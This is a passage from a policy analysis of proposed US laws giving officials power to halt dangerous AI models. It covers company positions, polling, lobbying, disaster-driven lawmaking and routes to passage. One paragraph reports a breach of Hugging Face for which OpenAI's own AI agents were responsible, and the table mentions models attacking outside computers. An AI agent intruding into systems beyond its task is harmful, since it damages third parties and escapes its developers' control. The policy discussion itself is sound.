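Anthropic supports a power to block dangerous models, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further. In November he disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies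 are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made rivals accept similar delays would reduce the competitive disadvantage Anthropic faces when it acts cautiously.

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that slow its competitors. The charge is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, than against the FRONTIER Act, whose computing threshold could cover a new company with no revenue.

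OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each limit lifted only after developers show adequate safeguards. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal alone would not let officials stop a company that breaks the agreement. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman in backing Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Politicians responded coolly, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes "political intransigence" in Washington.

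In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would make a halt easier to verify, but the signatories did not request a halt power. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent but called the risk from present models low. These are informed judgments, but nobody can check them against past cases.

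Safety groups agree more about the danger than about the bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute support the Kill Switch Act, while others think no federal law is worth having if it overrides state rules. Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned polling in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, which is close to Verasight's result from the same year.

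Lobbying totals cover every issue a company lobbied on, so they reveal little about halt powers in particular. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Gold describes Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as a top target of the industry in his failed run for Congress. His defeat doesn't prove that the money decided the race, but other legislators will have noticed it. Bores has since founded an organization that commissioned the September poll in which AI ranked last.

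### Whether legislatures wait for disasters

Solender writes that the parties in Congress now cooperate most often after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. Only the gun law closely followed a particular disaster, the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, while the other two had longer histories.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such moments in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they can move a problem up the agenda. How far it moves depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Congress had argued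 about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The following spring, Congress passed a bioterrorism law by 425 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, but it had already authorized grants for public health preparedness in 2000. The attacks had more effect on funding. Federal health spending on bioterrorism rose roughly tenfold in a year, to about $3 billion. The letters were not the only cause, since September 11 had happened only weeks earlier. In 2006 Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law, partly because of bird flu, which had not caused a pandemic, and partly because Hurricane Katrina had exposed weak emergency planning.

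California legislators went further even though no AI disaster had occurred. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047, whose shutdown requirement covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost and could create false confidence about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which had no shutdown requirement.

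Legislatures do act before disasters, but the laws they pass then tend to be weaker or poorly funded. The record cannot show how often this happens, because people remember disasters that led to laws better than warnings that didn't.

The Hugging Face breach meets part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and showed that much worse attacks were possible, but it directly harmed one company, and OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible before the public did. The breach gave sponsors of the Kill Switch bill a better argument, but they had already written the bill. Their draft is stamped eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The employees' warnings in September then revived interest in several bills. The breach and the warnings put halt powers on the agenda but did not produce a vote.

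### What could get a law passed early

| Route | Why it helps | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching the power to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense act | Members who are indifferent to AI will vote for it | Little debate, and leaders can remove it in private negotiations |
| Limiting it to models already attacking outside computers | The danger is visible and few companies would object | No power over training runs or models that fail a safety test |
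| Winning industry support | Fewer opponents and less election spending against sponsors | Higher standards of proof, slower orders or weaker state laws |
| Winning the president's support | No veto | Fewer limits on how officials use the power |

Congress has responded to a near miss before by attaching new rules to a larger bill. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Nobody was hurt, but the next year Congress tightened controls on such shipments as part of an antiterrorism law that the Oklahoma City bombing had made urgent.

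Adding Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to a defense bill need not weaken the text, whereas the other routes usually require concessions. The section could be added without the Act's three-year override of state laws, which would remove one reason for Democrats to object. But Republicans who support the Act partly because it replaces state laws might then lose interest. The negotiators would also need Senate leaders to agree and Trump to sign the whole package.
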